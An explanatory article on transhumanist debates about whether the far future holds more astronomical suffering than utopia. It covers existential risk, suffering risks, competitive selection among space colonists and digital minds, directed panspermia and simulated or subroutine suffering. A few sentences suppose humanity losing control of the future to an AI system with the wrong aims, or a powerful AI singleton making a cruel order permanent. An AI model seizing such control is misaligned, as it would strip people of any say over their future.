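# Nightmare futures in transhumanist thought, and whether they are more likely than utopias

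## What a nightmare future is and how transhumanists came to discuss it

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and involuntary suffering. Many transhumanists expect success to lead to a utopia, a lasting future that is very good for nearly everyone living in it. A smaller number of writers, several of them in or near the movement, argue that the same technology could lead to a nightmare future, a lasting one in which very many beings have lives dominated by severe suffering. The two camps disagree about which outcome is more likely, how much happiness or misery each would contain, and how to weigh happiness against misery. Both have to rely almost entirely on argument, because nobody has settled another star system or, as far as anyone can tell, built a computer that suffers.

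### Hopes and early doubts

Transhumanist hopes are older than the word "transhumanism". In *Daedalus* (1923), the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane foresaw a wealthier society in which genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Bertrand Russell replied a year later in *Icarus* that unless people also became kinder, technological power would mainly make them better at harming one another. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957 for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole, not just in scattered individuals. An organised movement formed in the 1990s. Max More wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), partly to give the subject a more academic footing.

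Transhumanists never claimed that their project was safe. Rubin's critical chapter *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008) quotes the Transhumanist FAQ, in which Bostrom wrote that the gravest existential risks of the coming decades "will be of our own making". On Rubin's reading, transhumanists answer that people will need the dangerous technologies to contain the dangers. For instance, genetic engineering may make engineered epidemics possible, but doctors will also need it to find the cures.

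Pearce holds the most ambitious version of the hope. In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) recalled publishing an online manifesto in 1995 that called for the use of biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In it, he predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would be a precisely dateable event, some time in the next thousand years. In the abstract of the manifesto, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he writes that the pathways of pain and malaise evolved only because they helped genes to spread. If that is right, a mind can do without them, and genome editing, new drugs and neurotechnology could in principle replace them with something better. He proposes that people run on "gradients of bliss", so that better and worse feelings still guide behaviour but even the worst moments are pleasant. He would extend this to other animals and to any suffering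 creatures on other planets. He calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

Rubin doubts that people should want this. He suggests that if such a rescue fleet arrived on Earth to rebuild human psychology and the planet's ecology for everyone's good, it would probably cause alarm. He also suspects that Pearce's premises keep leading Pearce back towards a world of people wired up to pleasure. The objection matters when comparing good and bad futures, because one person's near-perfect world may strike another as a loss. But Rubin is objecting to the wrong kind of happiness. The idea that technology might multiply misery took longer to appear in print.

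### From lost potential to astronomical suffering

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), published in the association's journal, sorts risks by scope, from one person to the whole of humankind, and by intensity. Victims can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly, and Bostrom's examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By this test, even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade would be endurable for humanity as a whole, though it would be terminal for many of its victims.

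He divided existential risks into four classes:

- **Bangs.** Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches.** Humans live on but can never develop into anything beyond the human condition.
- **Shrieks.** A posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything that people value.

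Suffering hardly figures in this scheme. Bostrom measures each outcome against what humanity might have had, and a future can fall short by being small or dull as well as by being horrible. He comes closest to discussing suffering when he imagines an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that improves itself until it can impose its preferences on everybody else. He adds in brackets that in the worst case the resulting world "would be worse than worthless". He also notes that his definition of a bang assumes that it is not worse to be alive.

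*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four classes with plainer ones. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the highest feasible level of technology. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches that level in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects but later loses them permanently. Bostrom also extended the grid so that scope ran up to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that one could add a further step, "hellish severity", since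 on some theories of value there are states much worse than nonexistence, but he sets the possibility aside.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it strictly would treat a dead universe and a hellish one alike, since both are failures, and would see no reason to accept slightly more risk of the first for much less risk of the second. Bostrom grants that some existential catastrophes are worse than others, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented another that was otherwise certain and worse. But he does not rank catastrophes by how much suffering they contain.

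The essayist Brian Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that humanity could survive and still lose control of the future, either through competition or to an AI system with the wrong aims. Even people in full control, he argues, might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate sentient creatures in vast numbers, or run useful programs that happen to suffer. Tomasik favours a bargain in which people who worry about suffering let space colonisation go ahead in return for safeguards. He does not recommend campaigning to stop colonisation, because he expects that such a campaign would almost certainly fail.

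Althaus and Gloor defined the worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and they credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. Their own wording, as last edited in 2019, is slightly different. It refers to events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the expected future suffering that people can influence. The two definitions will usually pick out the same events. But if expected suffering is already so large that an event a thousand times worse than all of Earth's history would be tiny by comparison, that event would be an s-risk only under the first definition.

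Some of the people who hope for a transhumanist utopia also worry about nightmare futures. Pearce sits on the advisory board of the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the entry on him at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The subject has also reached academic journals, where opinion is divided. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's cosmic future, but rejects Torres's bleak picture and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering alongside extinction and the failure to create positive value, partly because reducing one of these risks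 may increase another.

### Suffering that fills a life

DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes the concern about nightmare futures as one about beings who "have lives dominated by severe suffering". A future of long, good lives with some illness and grief in them would not be a nightmare. The difference is partly the amount of suffering and partly whether anything in the sufferer's own life can make up for it. Someone who goes through a painful operation may later judge that their own pain was worth it. A life filled with suffering has no good years to set against the bad ones, so only happiness in somebody else's life could make up for it, and whether that can ever count as compensation is a much harder moral question.

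A life filled with suffering can be short. Tomasik points out that most wild animals die painfully soon after birth, so a faithful simulation of nature would contain enormous numbers of very short lives with little in them but distress. By contrast, Bostrom observes that minds that exist as software have potentially unlimited life spans, and could live through the same stretch of experience slowly on a slow computer or in a brief moment on a fast one. Transhumanists usually count unlimited life spans as an attraction, but ageing limits how long a person can suffer, and a technology that removes that limit could also remove it for prisoners.

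### More suffering than now, more than happiness, worse than nothing

People who predict a bad future may mean that it will contain more suffering than the present, that it will contain more suffering than happiness, or that it will be worse than a universe with nobody in it. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Growth alone is almost enough to show that the future will contain more suffering than the present. Tomasik notes that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harnessed much more of it could run many orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now, and total suffering would probably rise unless suffering were exceedingly rare in those computations. Tomasik's estimate of about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces is likewise about total suffering.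 It doesn't count happiness, so the future he has in mind could still be delightful for almost everybody in it.

The total amount of suffering in a future doesn't determine whether suffering outweighs happiness. A few thousand people surviving on a wrecked planet might suffer less in total than the billions alive now, because there are so few of them, and still have more misery than joy. A huge civilisation could contain more suffering than the world does today, but even more happiness. Despite its warnings, the Center on Long-Term Risk essay considers it plausible that the future holds more happiness than suffering when possible outcomes are averaged by probability, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering are given roughly equal weight.

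To call a future worse than an empty universe, one needs a moral premise as well: an exchange rate, which states how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Let H be the happiness in a future and S the suffering, in units that match for intensity and duration, and let r be the exchange rate. Leaving aside any other goods, such as knowledge or beauty, the future is worse than nothing if

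H < r × S.

If r is 1, this means the future contains more suffering than happiness. If r is 100, a future with fifty times as much happiness as suffering is still worse than nothing. So a person can, without making an arithmetic error, expect the future to contain far more happiness than suffering and still prefer that it never come about.

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor show how much these judgements can differ by imagining a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that creates 10^25 unhappy ones. The event is plainly an s-risk, since the unhappy beings outnumber today's human population by more than a quadrillion to one. Yet there is only one of them for every ten billion happy individuals. At that ratio, Earth today would have at most one unhappy person. Humanity has neither died out nor lost most of its potential, so the event is not an existential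 catastrophe. (Althaus and Gloor allow one weak exception, since the future would have been even better if those 10^25 beings had been happy too.) Conversely, a sudden and painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without being an s-risk.

Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization* discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a joyful city whose happiness depends on one child suffering alone in a locked, dark room. Tomasik argues that readers who feel the city should not exist ought to reconsider their support for colonising space, and that those who would accept it should bear in mind that almost any real future would be worse. The story is an imperfect parallel to Althaus and Gloor's numbers, in which there is one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, a ratio that may sound negligible. The joy in Le Guin's city requires the child's misery, whereas the 10^35 happy individuals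 do not need the 10^25 unhappy ones and could presumably try to help them.

### Digital minds, singletons and suffering-focused ethics

Populations of this size are easier to imagine if most of their members are digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, whether copied from brains or built from scratch. To copy a brain, engineers would have to scan it in great detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run that network as a program. Bostrom gives 10^34 years as one lower bound on the biological human life that the reachable universe could support. His corresponding figure for brains running on computers is 10^54 years of subjective experience, or about 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Whether a program can feel anything is an open question. If it cannot, nobody would suffer in a digital hell or benefit from a digital paradise.

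A singleton is a single agent or order of government able to determine the course of a whole civilisation, such as a world state or a very powerful AI system. Writers on the far future care about singletons mainly because, without one, rival groups may have to give up whatever slows them down, including kindness, to keep pace with each other. A singleton could end this competition, but it could also make a cruel order permanent, so its effect on the quality of the future would depend largely on whose aims it served.

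Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. The mildest count suffering somewhat more than an equal amount of happiness. The strictest hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, or for any suffering at all. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to happiness and suffering of the same intensity and duration. They also have reason to fear a nightmare future, but in their view a utopia with as much happiness would be as good as the nightmare is bad.

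### Likelihood, size and weight

Three quantities decide whether the long-term future looks good on the whole: how likely each kind of future is, how large it is, and how one weighs good against bad. If p stands for the probability of a given future, the expected value of the whole range is

V = the sum, over all possible futures, of p × (H − r × S).

The expected value of the future depends on more than whether a utopia or a nightmare is more likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a utopia has a 10% probability and would contain 1,000 units of happiness, that a nightmare has a 20% probability and would contain 100 units of suffering, and that the universe is otherwise empty. The nightmare is twice as likely as the utopia, but if a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness (an exchange rate of 1), the expected value is positive, at 100 − 20 = 80. If suffering counts ten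 times as much (an exchange rate of 10), the expected value is 100 − 200 = −100.

A note in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that the median future is less likely to be good than the average one, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it. A classical utilitarian could therefore expect a disappointing future and still think the gamble worth taking. A large universe is not in itself a reason for optimism, since the energy that could power 10^54 years of contented experience could also power as many years of torment.

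The formula also assumes that happiness and suffering can be measured on one scale, and that some finite amount of happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. People who believe that no amount of happiness can outweigh a life of torture reject the second assumption, so for them no utopia, however large, could make the sum positive.

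## Competition that removes what people value

A civilisation could lose what its members care about without a disaster and without anybody wanting the loss. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could turn out well, but the fear is that competition would strip away leisure, affection and concern for others wherever these slow growth. This would be a "whimper" in Bostrom's 2002 classification, and he gave the erosion of values by evolution as an example.

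Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights with them over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die out or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably have rejected the change if asked, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide refusal.

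### How small differences add up

For selection to work in this way, agents must differ from one another, pass their traits on to their successors, and grow at different rates because of those traits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of a population of digital minds spend part of their income on leisure, friendship and the comfort of their dependants, and that their numbers grow by 9% a year. The other 1% put everything into work and into copying themselves, and grow by 10%. After t years, the ratio of workaholics to everyone else is

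(1/99) × (1.10/1.09)^t.

The workaholics make up half the population after about 500 years and 99% of it after about 1,000. Neither group attacks the other, and the leisured group keeps growing throughout. Its members start to lose in absolute terms only when energy, space or customers run short and one group's growth comes at the other's expense.

Countries can currently survive uncompetitive policies. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any set of habits to stay advantageous long enough to take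 over. If progress slows or stops, the most competitive habits will have time to spread. Digital minds could speed up this process because they might be easy to copy and to modify for particular jobs.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two possible end points. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to buy parts of their thinking from specialised programs than to do it themselves, and those who insist on keeping a whole, human-like mind lose business to those who don't. Eventually, only efficient modules trading with one another may remain, in a technologically advanced society where nobody is conscious. In the second, workers stay conscious but give up nearly everything that makes life worth living. Humour, dancing, art and romance may have spread among humans partly because they advertised a person's health or talent. If future agents have more efficient ways to prove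 what they can do, these activities may no longer give them an advantage, and the most successful agents may be those who work without pause at dull tasks for tiny gains in output.

### Racing for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had already worked out what selection might do to space colonists. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build a colony at each one, and launch more seeds from there. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

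Let R be the resources a colony has available when it launches (after paying for its launch facilities), C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Where all the oases are still empty, each colony founds on average

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies. The frontier moves at speed x/T, where x is the distance from one generation of colonies to the next and T is the time between them. T includes the flight and also the years that a colony spends building up resources before it launches.

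Hanson argues that G must equal 1 at the front. If it were 2, the leading colonists would double in number each generation, and some could launch a little sooner or fly a little faster, accept heavier losses, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. This continues until the leaders have traded all their spare growth for speed. By then, a colony may launch an enormous number of seeds, expecting only one to survive. A colony that spent a century enjoying its oasis would lengthen T and fall behind. Hanson makes the same point in *The Great Filter*, writing that colonists who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate" become outnumbered.

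Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In his model, colonists leave behind vast resources that take too long to exploit. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up rather than stay to use these resources, if they had kept their ancestors' preferences. But Hanson was mainly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he admits that he has barely considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might come later and use what remains. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49. Those colonists might care about welfare, though the model gives no reason to expect it.

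The pressure may also be weaker than the model implies. Wei Dai, another participant in the mailing-list discussion of the paper, suggested that regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors mostly alone. In March 1998, Hanson replied that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but conceded that someone would have to build a model to find out. Selection also needs many generations. According to *Space races*, a paper on how fast a species could settle the universe, Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel in short hops. Colonists who made very long journeys would need only a few generations and could use limited resources. But this strategy isn't designed for speed, so internal competition might push colonists away from it.

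### Misery or an empty universe

None of this shows that anyone would suffer. Nobody suffers in Bostrom's world of unconscious modules. A classical utilitarian would regard that world as roughly as bad as extinction, while someone who cares only about preventing suffering would find nothing in it to regret. Bostrom's world of drudgery is harder to judge. He complains that it would be terribly impoverished, but the workers' lives could be impoverished without being agonizing. Hanson's paper is about what colonists would do and doesn't address how they would feel.

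Assadi explicitly leaves the question open and notes that futurists disagree about it. In his example, digital minds under competitive pressure might evolve either more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. If a joyful worker and a frightened one do the same job at the same cost, selection favors neither. Pearce's "gradients of bliss" would make the joyful worker feasible but not more competitive.

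Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, gives a more specific reason to expect pain. Early organisms followed fixed genetic scripts. Once animals could learn within their own lifetimes, they needed something to make them avoid whatever had just harmed them, and pain served that purpose. Tomasik thinks suffering is an important part of rapid learning, so future minds might suffer even without competitors, although they would be under less pressure to learn as fast as possible. He also thinks concern for the powerless will probably fade if hard competition returns. He would be "more sanguine" about a future without Darwinian competition, but still very worried about what people in full control might choose to simulate.

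The evidence linking learning to pain comes only from animals on Earth, and a program that corrects its errors may feel nothing. Competition therefore gives more reason to expect a loss of value than a nightmare. Predicting a nightmare also requires assuming that misery takes fewer resources or works better than the alternatives, or that it is a common side effect that competitors cannot remove without losing ground. The second assumption seems easier to believe, because a firm might gain nothing from relieving its workers' mild, needless suffering, and would fall slightly behind if it paid to do so.

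### What could stop the race

Assadi argues that humanity could avoid an evolutionary future in any of three situations.

- **World government.** A body with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are profitable but have effects nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years before breaking up would still have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.
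- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent actors might agree on limits and enforce them without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, and did the monitoring themselves. AI assistants, reliable lie detectors or a convergence of moral views might make such bargains easier on a larger scale.
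- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a community can ignore its competitors. The Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, may have kept a hunter-gatherer way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

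If each factor is 60% (another invented number), the product is about 22%. For equal factors to give a product of 1%, each would have to be about 22%, which means being roughly 78% confident that each safeguard would work even if the earlier ones had failed. That is a demanding requirement, because whatever prevents a world government, such as deep mistrust between great powers, may well prevent voluntary coordination too. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems first, so Assadi would multiply by the probability that neither happens. And because an evolutionary future need not be bad, the result is a bound on the probability of an unchosen future, which could be considerably higher than the probability of a terrible one.

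Bostrom's remedy is a singleton. He argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could work, by changing which traits evolution favours. A singleton could, for example, tax minds that do nothing but copy themselves and subsidise those that keep up friendships or art. Hanson (2003) similarly wrote on a mailing list that without unified control of the universe, there is "no such thing as taking over evolution" over long timescales. In his later work (Hanson 2008), our descendants' behaviour on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. According to Tomasik, Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

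A singleton may be worse than the competition it is meant to prevent, since it could also make a cruel order permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its elites would have no direct evidence of a better way of life and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi also suspects that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little, because the people who find the worry most convincing think that competition shapes history more than decisions do, and so have the least reason to expect a deliberate plan to work.

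### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

If defence has a strong advantage, not everyone would have to agree. It might be enough for a patient group to compete hard until it is safe and only then do what it cares about. Assadi credits this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and produce little welfare or negative welfare. Shulman argues that the Locusts need not take nearly everything, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at close to top speed and start creating happy lives only once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

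Their only handicap is the extra instruction that their probes carry. Each probe needs an AI system, star maps and a great store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An order to produce welfare later on might add one part in a billion to that. The data in turn might make up only a small part of the probe, most of which would be engines, shielding and equipment for building more probes. If the data accounts for a thousandth of the total, the instruction adds a trillionth. Suppose it slows the probe in the same proportion. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall behind by

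10^10 light-years × 10^−12 = 0.01 light-years.

Differences in the spacing of stars and collisions with debris would matter far more. Even if Shulman has underestimated the handicap by a factor of a million, the gap would be only 10,000 light-years, while large galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for anyone to catch them, so the race between the Locusts and the Eudaimonians ends after some billions of light-years. Without that limit, any handicap would eventually decide the race. If the Eudaimonians were a trillionth slower, they would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would surround them and take almost everything beyond. Taking apart a solar system to gain a little speed also makes sense only while many empty galaxies are left to claim, so the Eudaimonians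 would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached.

Hanson's model depends on colonists' values varying or changing, but Shulman thinks probes could keep theirs. Although living things make copying errors in every generation, computers can compare several copies of a file and use error-correcting codes to repair such errors. This protects the text of an instruction very well. It offers less protection if a probe redesigns itself or interprets the instruction in a new way, and none if the instruction was badly written.

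Hanson accepted that a group which controlled much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the unburned resources. But it would have to race as aggressively as everyone else and then stop at the right time, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right about the probes, but their designers would still have to agree to put off nearly all the benefits for billions of years.

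Another commenter raised the problem of defence. If attackers can easily seize a settled star, its owners may have to put all their resources into weapons, leaving nothing for happy lives. Shulman pointed to the huge distances between stars. He granted that the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which computers could get more done with the same energy. But the owners could still use up their resources quickly, before anyone arrived to take them. The Eudaimonians would then still get something out of each star, though less than they would by waiting.

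The same commenter doubted that anyone would launch such probes, since the happiness they created would bring their builders no benefit and a simple replicator would be easier to make. Shulman replied that the first launches would require a huge collective effort, and that few people would rally around replication for its own sake. Probes with a further purpose could offer their sponsors scientific information, a buffer against alien colonists, or even materials. He suggested that a civilisation could ship back the mass of Jupiter from within the galaxy over many millions of years, burning only a moderate part of it as fuel. The commenter objected that sponsors who paid for private digital paradises might fill them with suffering characters for their own entertainment. Shulman thought that people would probably pay for a little extra happiness elsewhere to make up for this, if it were cheap,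 and that the characters could be programs that acted out pain while enjoying the performance. The commenter eventually admitted to being at least somewhat too pessimistic.

Tomasik is more sceptical. He discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's more general version of the argument, which holds that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has the same incentive to survive and gather resources, so selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Tomasik agrees that far-sighted altruists may survive, but he expects them to remain a minority because corporations, states and rich people who hope to live for billions of years can be just as strategic.

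If he is right, Shulman's argument is only slightly reassuring, because it shows only that the Eudaimonians could keep their initial share of the frontier. If they launch a tenth of the probes, they may end up with about a tenth of the stars. At an exchange rate of 1, such a universe is better than nothing only if a typical Eudaimonian star produces more than nine times as much happiness as a typical Locust star produces net suffering. That is quite possible, since Shulman expects fuel, factories and weapons to leave the Locusts with little computing power for minds of any kind. At an exchange rate of 100, the required ratio rises to 900. For someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, the Eudaimonians' main benefit is that they occupy stars the Locusts would otherwise have taken.

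## Suffering as a by-product of a large civilisation

A civilisation that escapes the competition Hanson and Assadi describe could still cause vast suffering as a side effect of pursuing other goals, even if its members keep their values and hardly any of them wish anyone harm. DiGiovanni calls this an incidental s-risk. It is most plausible when one of the most efficient ways to reach a goal also hurts large numbers of beings. Such a civilisation might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate whole worlds, run learning programs inside larger machines, or employ digital workers. Of these, only wild animals exist today in a form that most people agree can suffer.

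### Animals on other planets

Colonists could terraform a planet, which means changing its air and climate until plants and animals from Earth can live there. Someone could also send microbes to a lifeless planet and let them evolve, which is called directed panspermia.

Terraforming may never happen on a large scale. Tomasik estimates that it would take thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, if it is feasible at all. He expects digital minds as intelligent as humans within a few hundred years, and they would not need breathable air. A commenter in the online discussion *Wild animal welfare in the far future* expects that people will find it easier to build artificial habitats in space than to terraform planets, and so will not spread many vertebrates.

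Seeding a planet with microbes is much easier. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes lightweight probes with sails, which lasers on or near Earth would push to high speed. In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) think that humans could soon attempt this and perhaps succeed. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, they think a 1 kg container of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough, and the spores could survive for millions of years on the way. A single country, or perhaps a rich enthusiast, might manage such a project without asking anyone else.

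People could have generous reasons for sending life to other solar systems. Sivula points out that Earth can support life for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, a fairly cheap probe might secure an enormous amount of value. Humanity might also die out before launching one, which is a reason to hurry.

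The result would be a nightmare only if the microbes evolved into animals that can feel, and those animals' lives contained more suffering than happiness. The main reason to expect more suffering is that most animals have far more young than can survive. Sivula reports that trout lay 200 to 6,000 eggs per breeding season and bullfrogs 6,000 to 20,000. In a stable population, an average pair has only two offspring that survive to breed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs in its lifetime and that 95% of them die before they can feel anything. Of the other 500 young, 498 still die before breeding, many by starving or being eaten. If these short lives contain more pain than pleasure, the two survivors would have to be very happy to make up for them.

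Sivula notes that researchers still dispute whether suffering dominates nature on Earth, and that consciousness may be an anomaly that evolution would not repeat elsewhere. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* argues more confidently that structural features of natural selection explain why suffering is so common on Earth and make it predictable on a seeded planet too. It also argues that, however much suffering there is in total, creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, which nobody who launches a probe can fulfil. The argument from natural selection seems to give better grounds for predicting large numbers of young than for predicting that they would suffer. Selection would often favour large broods on other planets too, but we cannot infer from this whether the young could feel anything.

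Centauri Dreams discounts this worry on the grounds that all life involves suffering and we choose to live anyway. This is a fair point about humans, most of whom live long enough to judge whether life is worth the suffering, but it is less persuasive about animals that die very young, such as tadpoles eaten on their first day.

Sandberg and Soryl call for a moratorium on seeding until people can predict its long-term results. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), defends a more general rule: nobody should take an effectively irreversible step that carries a real risk of catastrophe if they cannot reliably prevent the catastrophe and could wait without giving up comparable benefits. Sandberg and Soryl calculate that each year of waiting puts three more galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, out of reach as the universe expands. But billions of galaxies remain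 reachable, so a century of delay would lose less than a millionth of them.

Pearce's hope of relieving the suffering of animals on other planets is instead a reason to go into space sooner. Tomasik is doubtful because nobody has found any alien animals to rescue, many environmentalists would want to leave them alone, and a capsule that spreads life is easier to build than a probe that makes life better.

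### Simulated worlds

A civilisation with enormous computing power would have many uses for simulations. DiGiovanni suggests that it might simulate the evolution of life on many kinds of planets to learn what other intelligent civilisations are like and avoid harmful encounters with them. Military planners could also use simulations. Some game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that tend to end well. Tomasik imagines a far more advanced version that plays out whole battles, including the soldiers in them. He adds that people might simulate nature for its beauty, or keep simulated pets.

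Whether anyone in these worlds would suffer depends on how detailed the simulations need to be. Weather forecasters don't model every molecule of air, and a general might not need to reproduce soldiers' terror to predict how many will run away. In Tomasik's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a sceptic called Alice suggests that mathematics could replace much of this trial and error by simulation. For instance, a planner who knows the payoff of each outcome and the probability that each action leads to it can solve for the best strategy directly. Tomasik's own character finds it hard to imagine this working for very specific problems with messy data, but concedes that he may lack imagination.

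Software could also act out pain without feeling it, as Shulman suggested for the characters in private digital paradises. This would probably be enough for entertainment, and it might need less computing power, since the program would only have to produce the outward signs of pain. It would be less useful for research. Someone who studies how fear affects a hunted animal's choices needs to model whatever produces the fear, and in some cases that may be enough to produce the feeling too. DiGiovanni expects that researchers might leave the suffering in to keep the simulation accurate, or to save time and effort. So the research simulations seem more worrying than the games, although few people would run them for pleasure.

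### Suffering subroutines

In programming, a subroutine is a self-contained piece of code that performs one task. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011 for processes inside a larger system that may matter morally, even though nobody set out to model a mind. Unlike a simulated mouse, which is a model of an organism, these processes are parts of a system built to do something else, such as run a factory or prove theorems.

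Tomasik's example is an AI system whose goal is to make progress in string theory. It divides its computing power among many "research teams", which work on the problem separately and compete for more computing power by producing good results. When a team makes a discovery, a reward signal spreads through the team and reinforces whatever led to the discovery. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards or penalties that follow. In a paper on the ethics of such programs, Tomasik has also suggested that some existing ones may be "marginally sentient".

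His case rests partly on global workspace theory, a scientific account of consciousness. According to one version of the theory, the brain goes through a cycle about ten times a second:

1. Many unconscious processes work on incoming information at the same time.
2. These processes form coalitions, each promoting a particular piece of information as the most important.
3. One coalition wins, and the brain broadcasts its message to all the other processes.
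4. The other processes update memories and inclinations, and the organism acts.

On this theory, the broadcast is the conscious experience. Tomasik finds similar patterns in newsrooms, stock exchanges and companies, where important news reaches the top and then goes out to everyone. He thinks they would probably also occur throughout an advanced AI system. But a theory about which information in a brain is conscious need not apply to everything that broadcasts information. A footnote to the dialogue quotes a summary of a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, which calls this inference "a big leap". Many people will also feel that an argument must be flawed if it implies that a stock exchange might be conscious. Tomasik says he does not know whether stock exchanges are conscious, but thinks we should take the possibility seriously.

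The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed stricter conditions, under which a system can suffer only if it is conscious, experiences the suffering as its own, has a state that feels bad, and cannot doubt that state. Few of the subroutines Tomasik has in mind would obviously meet all four. Tomasik replies that none of the conditions is strictly necessary as Metzinger intends it. A depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as their own experience, and someone who has stepped on a sharp object may be unsure whether it hurts. He is also willing to count any information that produces avoidance as a negative state. This is so permissive that, as Tomasik accepts, a simple version of it would include the interactions of fundamental particles.

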